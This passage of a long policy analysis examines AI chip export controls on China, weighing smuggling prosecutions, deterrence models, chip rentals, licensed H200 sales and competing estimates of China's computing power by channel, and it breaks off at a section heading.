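Other governments have brought cases. Singapore arrested three people over $390 million worth of servers in early 2025, and Taiwan has indicted nine over Nvidia's newer B300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*.

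### What a case reveals

Criminal investigators can search phones, compel companies to hand over documents and offer a defendant a lighter sentence for testimony, so they learn things that a researcher with shipping data can't. Court records now include a March 2024 conversation between Kelly and Zheng, for example. When Kelly drafted a message looking for partners to help move chips to Chinese buyers, Zheng allegedly answered within half an hour, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA," and went on to say that nobody could use their conversation as evidence.

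BIS can use what the Super Micro case revealed. The dummy servers show how a smuggler might fake a satisfactory end-use check, which is a reason to put less trust in the agency's count of such checks. The false leases suggest that BIS would do better to check whether a buyer has enough power and floor space to run what it has bought.

The charges involving Megaspeed may also confirm a smuggling route that researchers had only assumed. When CNAS modelled smuggling in 2025, it assumed that some smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, bought chips in bulk and re-exported a portion. If prosecutors are right, Megaspeed, which sells remote access, did roughly this. The alleged smuggling has therefore given investigators a way to examine a company whose rentals of computing power they could not have investigated directly.

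Prosecutions have also affected the political argument. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, a claim that is much harder to maintain after a guilty plea. Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* quotes Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on China, who read the case as a sign of "enormous desperation" for advanced chips in the Chinese technology industry. If he is right, officials can also learn something from the case about the quality and supply of China's domestic chips.

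Other sources also produce such knowledge. CNAS published its estimate before prosecutors had announced any of the American cases described here. The estimate relied on reporting by six news outlets and on 132 advertisements for restricted chips that CNAS researchers found on three Chinese online marketplaces. A prosecution adds sworn testimony and internal documents, but usually much later. Prosecuted cases are also a biased sample, because investigators catch careless smugglers more easily than careful ones, who may use different routes.

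The bias matters most when someone reads a trend into the number of cases. In the simplest model, the number of cases equals the number of smuggling schemes multiplied by the chance that investigators detect each one. Suppose there are five cases one year and ten the next. If the first year had 100 schemes and a detection rate of 5%, several different changes would explain the rise:

| Second year | Schemes | Detection rate | Cases |
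|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling doubles | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Detection doubles | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Smuggling halves, detection quadruples | 50 | 20% | 10 |

Hiring more agents would probably raise the detection rate, so a bigger budget could produce more cases whether smuggling was rising or falling. The trend is even harder to read because cases lag behind the smuggling. David Rybicki, a defence lawyer whom Gerut interviewed, says that most investigations take years, and the 2026 charges against Lui concern shipments in 2023 and 2024. Burnham more or less concedes the point when he calls for stronger enforcement so that the next billion-dollar case "marks real progress, rather than exposing just how much slipped through".

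Supporters can accept that the count is ambiguous and still value each case. Ten cases may not show whether smuggling rose, but they give ten examples of how it is done and set a minimum for how much got through in the past. These are good reasons to prosecute and to publish the details, but not to set a target for the number of cases.

### Whether prosecution deters

Officials also expect prosecutions to discourage other smugglers. Jay Clayton, the US attorney who announced the Super Micro charges, said that without swift action against such crimes "the law is meaningless". The standard analysis of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker, who argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that people commit a crime when they expect to gain more from it than from obeying the law.

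Suppose a smuggler gains *G* if nobody detects the scheme and suffers a net loss *L* if someone does, and that the chance of detection is *p*. On average the scheme yields

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*

This is zero, and the smuggler breaks even, when *L* = *G* × (1 − *p*) / *p*. For a gain of $50 million, the results are as follows.

| Chance of detection | Loss at which the smuggler breaks even |
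|---|---|
| 50% | $50 million |
| 25% | $150 million |
| 10% | $450 million |
| 5% | $950 million |

At a 25% chance of detection, for example, the smuggler has a 75% chance of gaining $50 million and a 25% chance of losing $150 million, so the expected profit is zero. That loss must be in addition to forfeiting the gain. If the smuggler has already been paid when caught, the total penalty must therefore be $200 million at a 25% chance of detection and $500 million at 10%.

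The largest civil penalty for an expensive shipment is twice the value of the transaction. If the $50 million is the profit on a $150 million sale, BIS can impose at most $300 million. That is more than enough to deter the smuggler if the chance of detection is 25%, but much too little if it is 10%. BIS does sometimes impose the maximum. Applied Materials paid $252 million for illegally shipping chip-making equipment worth $126 million. If a third of those sales had been profit (an invented figure), the company would have expected to gain from the violation only if it thought the chance of detection was below about 17%.

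Small front companies could rarely pay such a penalty, so the real threat to the people behind them is prison. Becker's model can count a prison sentence as the amount of money a person would give up to avoid it, which for many people is presumably a great deal. But maximum sentences are a poor guide to actual ones. The man on BIS's fiscal 2025 list whose case concerned chip-making equipment received four months.

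Nobody knows how likely chip smuggling is to be detected, because nobody knows how many schemes there are. Smugglers therefore act on their own guesses. Zheng's alleged belief that his messages could never become evidence suggests that his guess was low.

Criminologists have mostly found that the chance of getting caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment does. This counts against an implication of Becker's model, that it could make sense to catch few offenders and punish them very heavily, because detecting crimes is expensive and raising a fine costs the government almost nothing. Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that making long prison sentences longer deters little, while a visible risk of capture can deter a lot. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky studied Buenos Aires after a terrorist attack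 in 1994, when the government posted police outside Jewish institutions around the city. Car thefts on those blocks fell by about 75% relative to other blocks. By contrast, David Lee and Justin McCrary found hardly any drop in offending among young offenders in Florida at 18, when courts begin to punish them as adults.

Most of this research concerns street crime. A smuggler who plans a $170 million purchase over several months may well calculate more carefully than a car thief, and so respond more to a heavy penalty. Even so, the findings favour spending on detection over pursuing record fines. In the table above, raising the chance of detection from 10% to 25% has the same effect as tripling the smuggler's loss. Several of CNAS's proposals would raise the chance of detection, including rewards for whistleblowers, a duty to notify BIS when controlled chips change hands, and software that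 lets an owner prove that a chip is not in China.

Nagin also distinguished between police who prevent a crime by being present and police who catch the offender afterwards, and found much stronger evidence that the first group deters crime. For chips, the closest equivalent to that first group is a supplier that refuses a suspicious order. The $170 million purchase failed because of such a refusal, and most refusals never lead to a prosecution. Fear of prosecution may still be why suppliers check their customers so carefully. The rise in voluntary disclosures that Axelrod reported fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

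### Owning a chip and renting one

Smuggling could deserve priority even if it is the smaller channel, because a smuggled chip is harder to control than a rented one. A company that has smuggled a chip into China owns it and can use it until it breaks or becomes obsolete. American officials can't switch it off, see how it is being used or get it back. A company that rents a chip abroad can use it only as long as the provider allows, and a government with authority over the provider can end the rental. *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China*, by Janet Egan of CNAS and Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power, recommends a related policy for lawful sales. The same difference between owning and renting applies to smuggled chips.

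The difference can change which channel deserves more effort. In the earlier invented example of how counts mislead, a unit of BIS effort kept 1,000 H100e out of restricted hands if spent on smuggling and 3,000 if spent on rentals. Suppose a smuggled chip works for five years, while the rentals would have ended after one year anyway. Effort on smuggling then prevents 5,000 chip-years of use and effort on rentals only 3,000, so smuggling becomes the better target. The two are equal if the rentals would have lasted 20 months.

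The United States left rentals out of its chip rules for about four years after October 2022. The power to cut off access has little effect if nobody uses it, and over a period that long the same arithmetic favours acting on rentals. Renting can also have a permanent benefit, because a company that rents a cluster for three months to train a model keeps the model when the contract ends and can then run it on whatever chips it has. Smuggled chips, by contrast, lose value over time. Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems, and each new generation makes older chips less competitive.

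Ownership probably matters most for military work. An army would be reluctant to run secret programs in a foreign company's data centre, where the operator or another government might observe them or shut them down, but it could run them on smuggled chips in its own building. Prosecutors allege that some of the chips in the Megaspeed scheme went to a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. The argument for putting smuggling first is therefore stronger if the controls are mainly meant to limit Chinese weapons and surveillance, as BIS said in 2022, than if they are mainly meant to slow frontier commercial developers, who can do much of their work on rented chips.

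## The case that policing supply does not decide the outcome

Sceptics of supply controls doubt that closing the right channel would leave Chinese developers with much weaker models, which critics and defenders of BIS's priorities both assume. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls it outdated to see American chips as a "permanent chokepoint". One of its reasons is that smuggling is so hard to stop, but that could also be used to argue for more enforcement agents. A deeper version of the sceptics' argument comes from research on nuclear weapons.

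### What states needed to build a centrifuge

Counter-proliferation, the effort to stop states from obtaining the materials and technology for weapons of mass destruction, has long relied on export controls. These controls cover equipment such as gas centrifuges, fast-spinning tubes that separate the kind of uranium used in bombs from the heavier, more common kind. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argued that export controls can no longer keep states from acquiring centrifuges, because nearly any state can build a simple one without foreign help or controlled materials. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had advised the State Department, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*.

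Kemp gives the details in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense*, a 2014 collection on nuclear policy. Of 20 countries with centrifuge programmes, 17 started with simple machines that export controls hardly restrict, and 14 developed them to a standard suitable for making weapons without foreign help. On average, a programme took about two years to get a basic machine ready for mass production. The American and British teams of 1960 took about 15 months, with at most 15 technical staff and the sort of equipment found in a college workshop. The British ran their first centrifuges on hi-fi amplifiers. Australia's team never had more than six people and took almost six years. Making enough uranium for one bomb a year would take a plant with about 5,000 machines, which Kemp thought a state could build for less than $10 million.

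The United States had helped by publishing the design in reports by Gernot Zippe, an engineer who had worked on Soviet centrifuges as a prisoner of war. It released the reports between 1958 and 1960 and only afterwards tried to make such research secret.

Kemp also thought governments were focused on the wrong source of proliferation. The best-known cause of centrifuge proliferation is the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who stole Dutch designs and later sold them to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Kemp argued that Khan's drawings probably slowed Pakistan down, because they were incomplete and showed a machine that was very hard to make. Khan's customers also ran a greater risk of discovery, because intelligence agencies were watching him. The United States learned of the Soviet Union's centrifuge plants only after the Soviet collapse, some 34 years after the first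 large one opened. A government that judged its success by the smuggling rings it broke up would have missed most of the spread of centrifuges.

Kemp concluded that governments should pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons, such as fear of a neighbour or a wish for status. But he did not want to abolish export controls. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his view that they still limit the spread of higher-performance centrifuges and can add to the difficulties of badly organised states such as Libya. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the UN's nuclear agency who broadly supports Kemp, adds in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that controls slow states down, because engineers working alone have to find and fix every fault.

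Nearly all the countries on Kemp's list ended up with working centrifuges, so the list can't show how many others gave up or never tried because the equipment was hard to get. Several of the listed countries were also leading industrial powers. Iraq's experience suggests that foreign help could matter a good deal. exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* describes an Iraqi programme that started in 1987, soon had numerous problems making parts, and came to depend on contacts at the firm H+H. Kemp himself names Iraq as one of two countries that gained time from foreign engineers. An early study by the American contractor Union Carbide, included in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, found that a small secret plant "would not be too difficult" to build but that a less developed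 country would need help to do it quickly.

### Where the comparison with chips fails

A state can build a nuclear bomb with crude centrifuges. They enrich uranium slowly, but the bomb works just as well, and the amount of uranium a bomb needs does not increase each year. AI developers, by contrast, compete with rivals whose chips keep improving, so chips as outdated as a 1960s centrifuge would be useless to them. They also need far more chips than the 5,000 simple centrifuges in Kemp's plant.

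Those chips are also much harder to make than a centrifuge, and making them depends on the few firms that supply the tools and the fast memory. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* criticizes the controls but quotes an expert who says Chinese firms still can't build the equipment needed to make the most advanced chips. In Kemp's terms, a leading AI chip resembles the high-performance centrifuge, which he agreed controls could restrain.

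Goswami (2026), in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, reaches a similar view from a wider set of cases. He finds that denial works best when a few cooperating countries control the supply chain, and he mentions the small number of advanced chip plants as a natural point of control. He still expects the American restrictions to speed up Chinese self-reliance. (He also puts nuclear technology in his most effective category, which is hard to square with Kemp's evidence on centrifuges.)

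Kemp's argument applies better to knowledge than to hardware. Developers publish many of their training methods, and anyone with an account can collect a model's answers, much as engineers in the 1960s could read Zippe's reports. But the United States has also agreed to sell China some of the hardware.

### Selling chips under licence

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 is well below both limits. It calculates as fast as the H100, so it counts as one H100e, but it has more and faster memory.

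An exporter must certify that its total shipments of a chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the number it has shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau. The cap therefore depends on US sales of the chip, not on how much computing power China already has.

The Chinese buyer must also follow know-your-customer rules and prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. The exporter has to list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. So BIS was already asking about remote access to these chips ten months before its general rule on rentals. Oddly, the January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites abroad, so the same company could have better prospects when applying for chips in Shanghai than in Malaysia.

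In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described H200 deliveries to China as negligible. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026).

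Nvidia then stopped shipping to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter to 25 October and had no plans to send more. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave no reason. If each chip cost $30,000, those sales would cover about 80,000 chips, which is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 reported in Hong Kong unless Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales. The Hong Kong figure comes from two anonymous sources, so it deserves some caution.

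These events partly support the sceptics. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers. If each had an allowance of 100,000 chips, the total would be a million, about seven times CNAS's median estimate for all the chips smuggled in 2024. A few licensing decisions could therefore matter more than several years of enforcement against smugglers. The Chinese government, rather than any American fine or inspection, held up the deliveries. It wants to reduce its dependence on American technology. But the episode doesn't show that supply is unimportant, since Chinese companies wanted the chips and mostly went without them.

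### Getting more from each chip

Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) compared models released between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months.

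The best-known example is DeepSeek, which says it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips in about 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta had used about 31 million hours on the comparably fast H100 to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which V3 matched or beat on most tests. Part of the saving came from a design that uses only about a twentieth of the model's parameters to process each word. DeepSeek's figure leaves out its earlier research and failed experiments, so it understates the computing needed to develop the model.

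A simple calculation shows what such progress does to the value of export controls. Suppose a Chinese developer has 1/*R* as much computing power as an American rival, both have the same methods, and neither adds any chips. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every *T* months, the Chinese developer reaches that capability later by

*T* × log₂ *R* months

With half the rival's computing power it has to wait for one halving, and with a quarter it has to wait for two.

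| Rival's advantage (*R*) | Delay if *T* = 5 months | Delay if *T* = 8 months | Delay if *T* = 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| 4 times | 10 months | 16 months | 28 months |
| 10 times | 17 months | 27 months | 47 months |

On the middle estimate, losing half its chips sets a developer back eight months, however many it had, and losing a tenth sets it back about five weeks. If smuggling supplied a tenth of a company's computing power, stopping it completely would be a great success by any count of enforcement cases but would barely affect when the company reached a given capability. The same would be true of rentals if they supplied only a tenth.

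But this calculation probably overstates the sceptics' case. It assumes that new methods reach everyone at once, but the leading American companies now keep many of theirs secret. Developers with few chips can also run fewer experiments, so they may discover fewer methods of their own. Efficiency also helps whoever has the most chips, so the Chinese developer in the calculation above never catches up. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that more efficient training lets more developers reach an existing capability, while the best-equipped ones use the same gains to reach a new one.

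It also covers only training. A company with half as many chips can serve about half as many users or run half as many AI agents, whatever methods both companies use. If capability in practice depends increasingly on how many agents a country can run, a cut in supply has a much larger effect than the table suggests.

### Huawei's output and its memory problem

Sceptics also expect China to replace American chips with its own. ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025) reports that after American restrictions cut Huawei off from TSMC, the company moved production of its Ascend chips to the mainland and by 2022 was making one slightly better than the original. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of Cold War export controls, says Huawei "adapted and roared back". However, CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites allegations that Huawei obtained more than two million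 chips from TSMC through front companies, so some of what looks like domestic supply may have come from a failure of enforcement.

Huawei's main chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C, which has roughly four-fifths of the H100's peak speed. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 of them in 2026 and up to 1.6 million processor dies for the whole Ascend line. (A die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating.) Each 910C needs two dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The number of finished chips is therefore the smaller of

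dies ÷ 2 and memory stacks ÷ 8

If all 1.6 million dies went into 910Cs, Huawei could make 800,000 chips, but it would need 6.4 million stacks of memory. The United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024, and Huawei had been using supplies from before then. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that the Chinese manufacturer CXMT might produce about two million stacks in 2026. That would be enough for 250,000 chips, or about 200,000 H100e. Even Huawei's full plan for the 910C would have come to less than 500,000 H100e, fewer than the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong.

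These forecasts may prove too low. Huawei announced in 2025 that it would put memory of its own design in its next chips, and Chinese spending on chip-making equipment rose by more than half early that year. But Nvidia is expanding too. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who favours the controls, predicted in December 2025 that Huawei's output of computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

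Whether domestic production defeats the controls depends on how long it takes. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, says the dispute is about how soon AI will become transformative and what China's chip industry will look like by then. If the decisive advances are two years away, Huawei's memory shortage matters a great deal, but if they are 15 years away, a protected home market may have made China's industry stronger than it would otherwise have been. Jensen Huang makes roughly the second argument in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, and Nvidia would profit if that argument prevailed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, opposes the chip sales to China, and his company competes with the Chinese developers that would use the chips.

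### Copying from American models

Distillation also lets a developer manage with fewer chips. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using distillation to copy its Claude models. It said they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and that MiniMax was responsible for most of the exchanges. The campaigns concentrated on skills such as programming, reasoning and the use of software tools.

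In the same month, OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek was still trying to copy its models. The committee had already concluded, in its April 2025 report *DeepSeek Unmasked*, that DeepSeek had very probably used distillation unlawfully. That report drew on information from OpenAI, so the two accounts are not independent. The American companies also have a commercial reason to attribute their rivals' progress to copying. Still, Anthropic's figures come from its own account records and are quite specific.

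If distillation works well, stopping a shipment of servers has no effect on an important source of capability. But distillation can probably replace only part of the work of training a model. Even if each of the 16 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the total would be 80 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, nearly 200 times as many. The copied answers seem to be most useful for refining a model that a company has already trained on its own or rented chips, and the company will need more chips to run the refined model. Anthropic argued that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because both the copying and the training that follows use computing power.

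A developer that relies on distillation also has to wait for someone else to build the stronger model. That may not matter much to a company content to stay a few months behind, but it makes distillation a poor way to overtake the leading developer.

### What Chinese developers say about shortage

The strongest evidence against the sceptics comes from the developers the controls are meant to restrain. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing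 power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at no more than 20%.

Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after a ten-day trip to several leading companies, also reports that shortages of computing power are holding Chinese AI back. It cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese industry. Prices point to scarcity too. In late October 2026 a mainland quote for a server with eight H200s was about three times as high as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment*, although servers may not have sold at that price.

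American controls caused only part of this shortage. Beijing's refusal to admit the H200s must have made it worse, and American companies also complain that they have too few chips. Chinese executives may exaggerate the shortage, since it gives them an excuse for trailing and helps them argue for import approvals or state support. DeepSeek's statement is harder to dismiss, because it appears in a technical report as an explanation of a specific weakness in the company's own model.

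The developers' accounts are good evidence that supply still matters. But they are compatible with the weaker claim that a given cut in supply delays Chinese models by months, and that Washington's licences and Beijing's import policy can change supply by more than enforcement does. If so, catching smugglers or restricting rentals could be worthwhile, but only in proportion to the computing power each channel provides.

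## How much computing power comes through each channel

The best public estimates of China's computing power by channel come from newsletters and research groups, not governments. BIS did not say how much computing power its November 2026 rule on remote access would affect, according to *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (EconoTimes, 2026). *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August the agency was still mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips overseas. On the central estimates, renting was the largest channel at the end of 2025 and supplied about twice as much computing power as smuggling, but the estimates are so uncertain that smuggling may have supplied more.

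### ChinaTalk's count

In the first part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, Aqib Zakaria tried to count every AI chip that Chinese companies had bought, made or smuggled, or could use remotely.

| Channel | Median (H100e) | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
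| Licensed purchase | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million | 16% |

The medians add up to about 2.84 million H100e. Halving remote access would remove 18% of the total, and halving smuggling would remove 8%. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given capability every eight months, an 18% loss would set developers back by a little over two months and an 8% loss by about one.

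The four figures are based on very different evidence. For licensed purchases, Zakaria could use the sales of public companies, mainly Nvidia. For domestic chips, he used production and shipment data. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the domestic total, and it is unclear how well its chips perform in practice.

For smuggling, Zakaria started with CNAS's median of 140,000 chips for 2024 and added his own estimate of 312,000 H100e for 2025. He got the 2025 estimate from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total and repeats this many thousands of times to get a range. The same simulation gave 240,000 before the Super Micro charges became public, so one indictment raised the estimate by 30% although the amount of smuggling had not changed.

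He also counted each of CNAS's chips as one H100e. About a third of the chips in CNAS's model were older A100s, each equivalent to roughly 0.3 H100e, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts the CNAS estimate to only 103,000 H100e. The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

Zakaria called the figure for remote access "the mother of all uncertainties". He estimated a range for each known project. The most important is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses with the American company Oracle. He then multiplied the sum by a guessed factor to allow for undiscovered rentals. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would answer.

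### Two checks on the total

In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimates the total from demand. He estimates that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and similar uses keep about 237,000 H100e busy at any moment. If the chips installed for this work are busy 55% of the time, China needs 431,000 H100e for it. He also estimates that training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If each training chip runs for four months a year at 80% use, it supplies 2,336 hours, so training needs another 128,000 H100e.

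That makes about 558,000 H100e. Corvino then assumed that only 20% of the chips China has acquired are in use at a given time, because the others are in transit, newly installed or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million, almost exactly Zakaria's total.

The match offers limited reassurance because the estimate is sensitive to the share of chips assumed to be in use. It would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. Corvino also seems to allow for idle chips twice, once in the 55% and again in the 20%. Dividing only the chips at work by 0.2 would give about 1.4 million. His method doesn't identify which channel the chips came through.

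As another check, a reader of the first article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). If officials meant 16-bit operations, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, fairly close to the 1.8 million H100e that Zakaria's medians imply for chips inside China. If they meant 8-bit operations, it equals only about 800,000.

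For scale, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone was using about 1.74 million H100e at that time.

### How Epoch AI estimated smuggling

Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI built one model of diversion and one of resale.

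The diversion model starts with allegations in indictments and news investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, together nearly nine-tenths of the total. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, using a detection rate of about 25%.

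The estimated total depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. If 150,000 H100e of the alleged smuggling really happened, the true total is 600,000 H100e at a detection rate of 25%. At 10% and 80%, the ends of the range Epoch AI considered, it is 1.5 million and less than 190,000. Epoch AI based the rate partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, reasoning that investigators who catch a repeat offender also learn about earlier shipments. That seems sensible, but it is an analogy. The diversion model's median was 530,000 H100e.

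The resale model, which borrows heavily from CNAS, multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI allowed for 38 to 150 sellers, each moving between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Mid-range values of about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips give 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total to about 145,000. Over both years, with newer chips converted to their H100 equivalent, the model's median estimate was 700,000 H100e.

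Epoch AI then averaged the two models, giving diversion more weight. Averaging narrows the range, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The narrower range would be justified if the two models' errors were unrelated, but the models share some news reports and even some cases, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

The evidence about Megaspeed has also changed since April. In a late-2025 audit, Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed had imported. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling, but the December charges linking it to the Super Micro case support the suspicion. If prosecutors are right, Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice, because it treated the two cases as separate.

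### A third or a fifth

Epoch AI estimated smuggled computing power at 660,000 H100e, roughly a third of China's total, while smuggling makes up 16% of ChinaTalk's total. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is higher, but most of the gap arises because its total leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is added to ChinaTalk's medians for domestic chips and licensed purchases, smuggling makes up 33% of the total. Adding the rented chips lowers that share to 22%.

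The first share describes the chips inside China, which may be what matters to someone worried about military use. A regulator deciding how to divide its effort between smuggling and rentals needs the second.

### How far the ranking can move

The amount of computing power that Chinese companies rent is even harder to estimate than the amount they smuggle. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, put it between 670,000 and about 9 million H100e. The upper figure is the most they could rent. King began with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips left 16 million, and removing the chips set aside for leading American developers left 11 million. Sorting through the smaller buyers reduced the total to 9 million. The lower figure comes from rentals that journalists have reported, and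 King thinks the true amount is probably close to it if those reports are accurate.

King's lower figure is almost the same as Epoch AI's median for smuggling. The next table shows how the shares change with different estimates. It uses ChinaTalk's medians for domestic chips and licensed purchases throughout.

| Estimates used | Remote access | Smuggling |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk's medians | 36% | 16% |
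| ChinaTalk's median for rentals, Epoch AI's for smuggling | 34% | 22% |
| King's lower figure for rentals, Epoch AI's median for smuggling | 25% | 24% |
| ChinaTalk's low end for rentals, high end for smuggling | 18% | 41% |
| ChinaTalk's high end for rentals, low end for smuggling | 54% | 6% |

The last two rows combine extremes and are unlikely. A rough calculation treats each 90% range as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and assumes the errors are independent. The probability that smuggling provided more computing power than remote access is then about one in nine using ChinaTalk's figures, or about one in four using Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling. Remote access was therefore probably the larger channel, but a policy that depends on this has a substantial chance of being based on a mistake.

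Some newer evidence puts smuggling higher. Patel, Doug and colleagues wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (November 2026) that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip supply chain. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converted this into a chip count, apparently by allowing 1,000 watts per chip. Epoch AI's figures, which include servers and other equipment, are about 1,450 watts for an H100 and 2,090 for a GB200. On those figures, 1.5 gigawatts could power about a million H100s or 720,000 GB200s, which amounts to between 1 million and 1.8 million H100e.

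That would put smuggling level with or above ChinaTalk's median for rentals. But the SemiAnalysis figure presumably covers most of 2026, when rentals may also have grown, and outsiders can't inspect the private data behind it. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) supported the figure in a follow-up, *No Red Flags*, using mismatched trade statistics. They say these statistics leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia.

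Grunewald also relays a report in The Information, in which two people who know a Megaspeed executive alleged that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. Depending on the chips, that could be 240,000 to 600,000 H100e, and it is unclear how much overlaps with the cases already in Epoch AI's database.

At the other extreme, shipping records examined by C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, document only about $13.4 million of diverted chips, or fewer than 450 chips at $30,000 each. Kondi (2026) accepts in *Covert Compute* that this understates the trade. The gap shows how much the larger estimates depend on allegations and assumptions about undetected smuggling.

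Estimates are closer for smuggling and renting combined. Grunewald estimates that the two channels supply almost half of China's computing power, and ChinaTalk's medians give 52%. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projects that closing both channels and withdrawing the H200 licences would raise American computing power in 2027 from six times China's to twelve times. If the American total stays the same, this means that China loses half of its computing power. So far, the licences would account for almost none of that loss, since Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China.

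These estimates are not fully independent. Grunewald co-wrote the CNAS estimate, which both ChinaTalk and Epoch AI built on, and King compares her own result with ChinaTalk's. Their similar results are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if each group had started from different data.

### Whether a unit is worth the same in each channel

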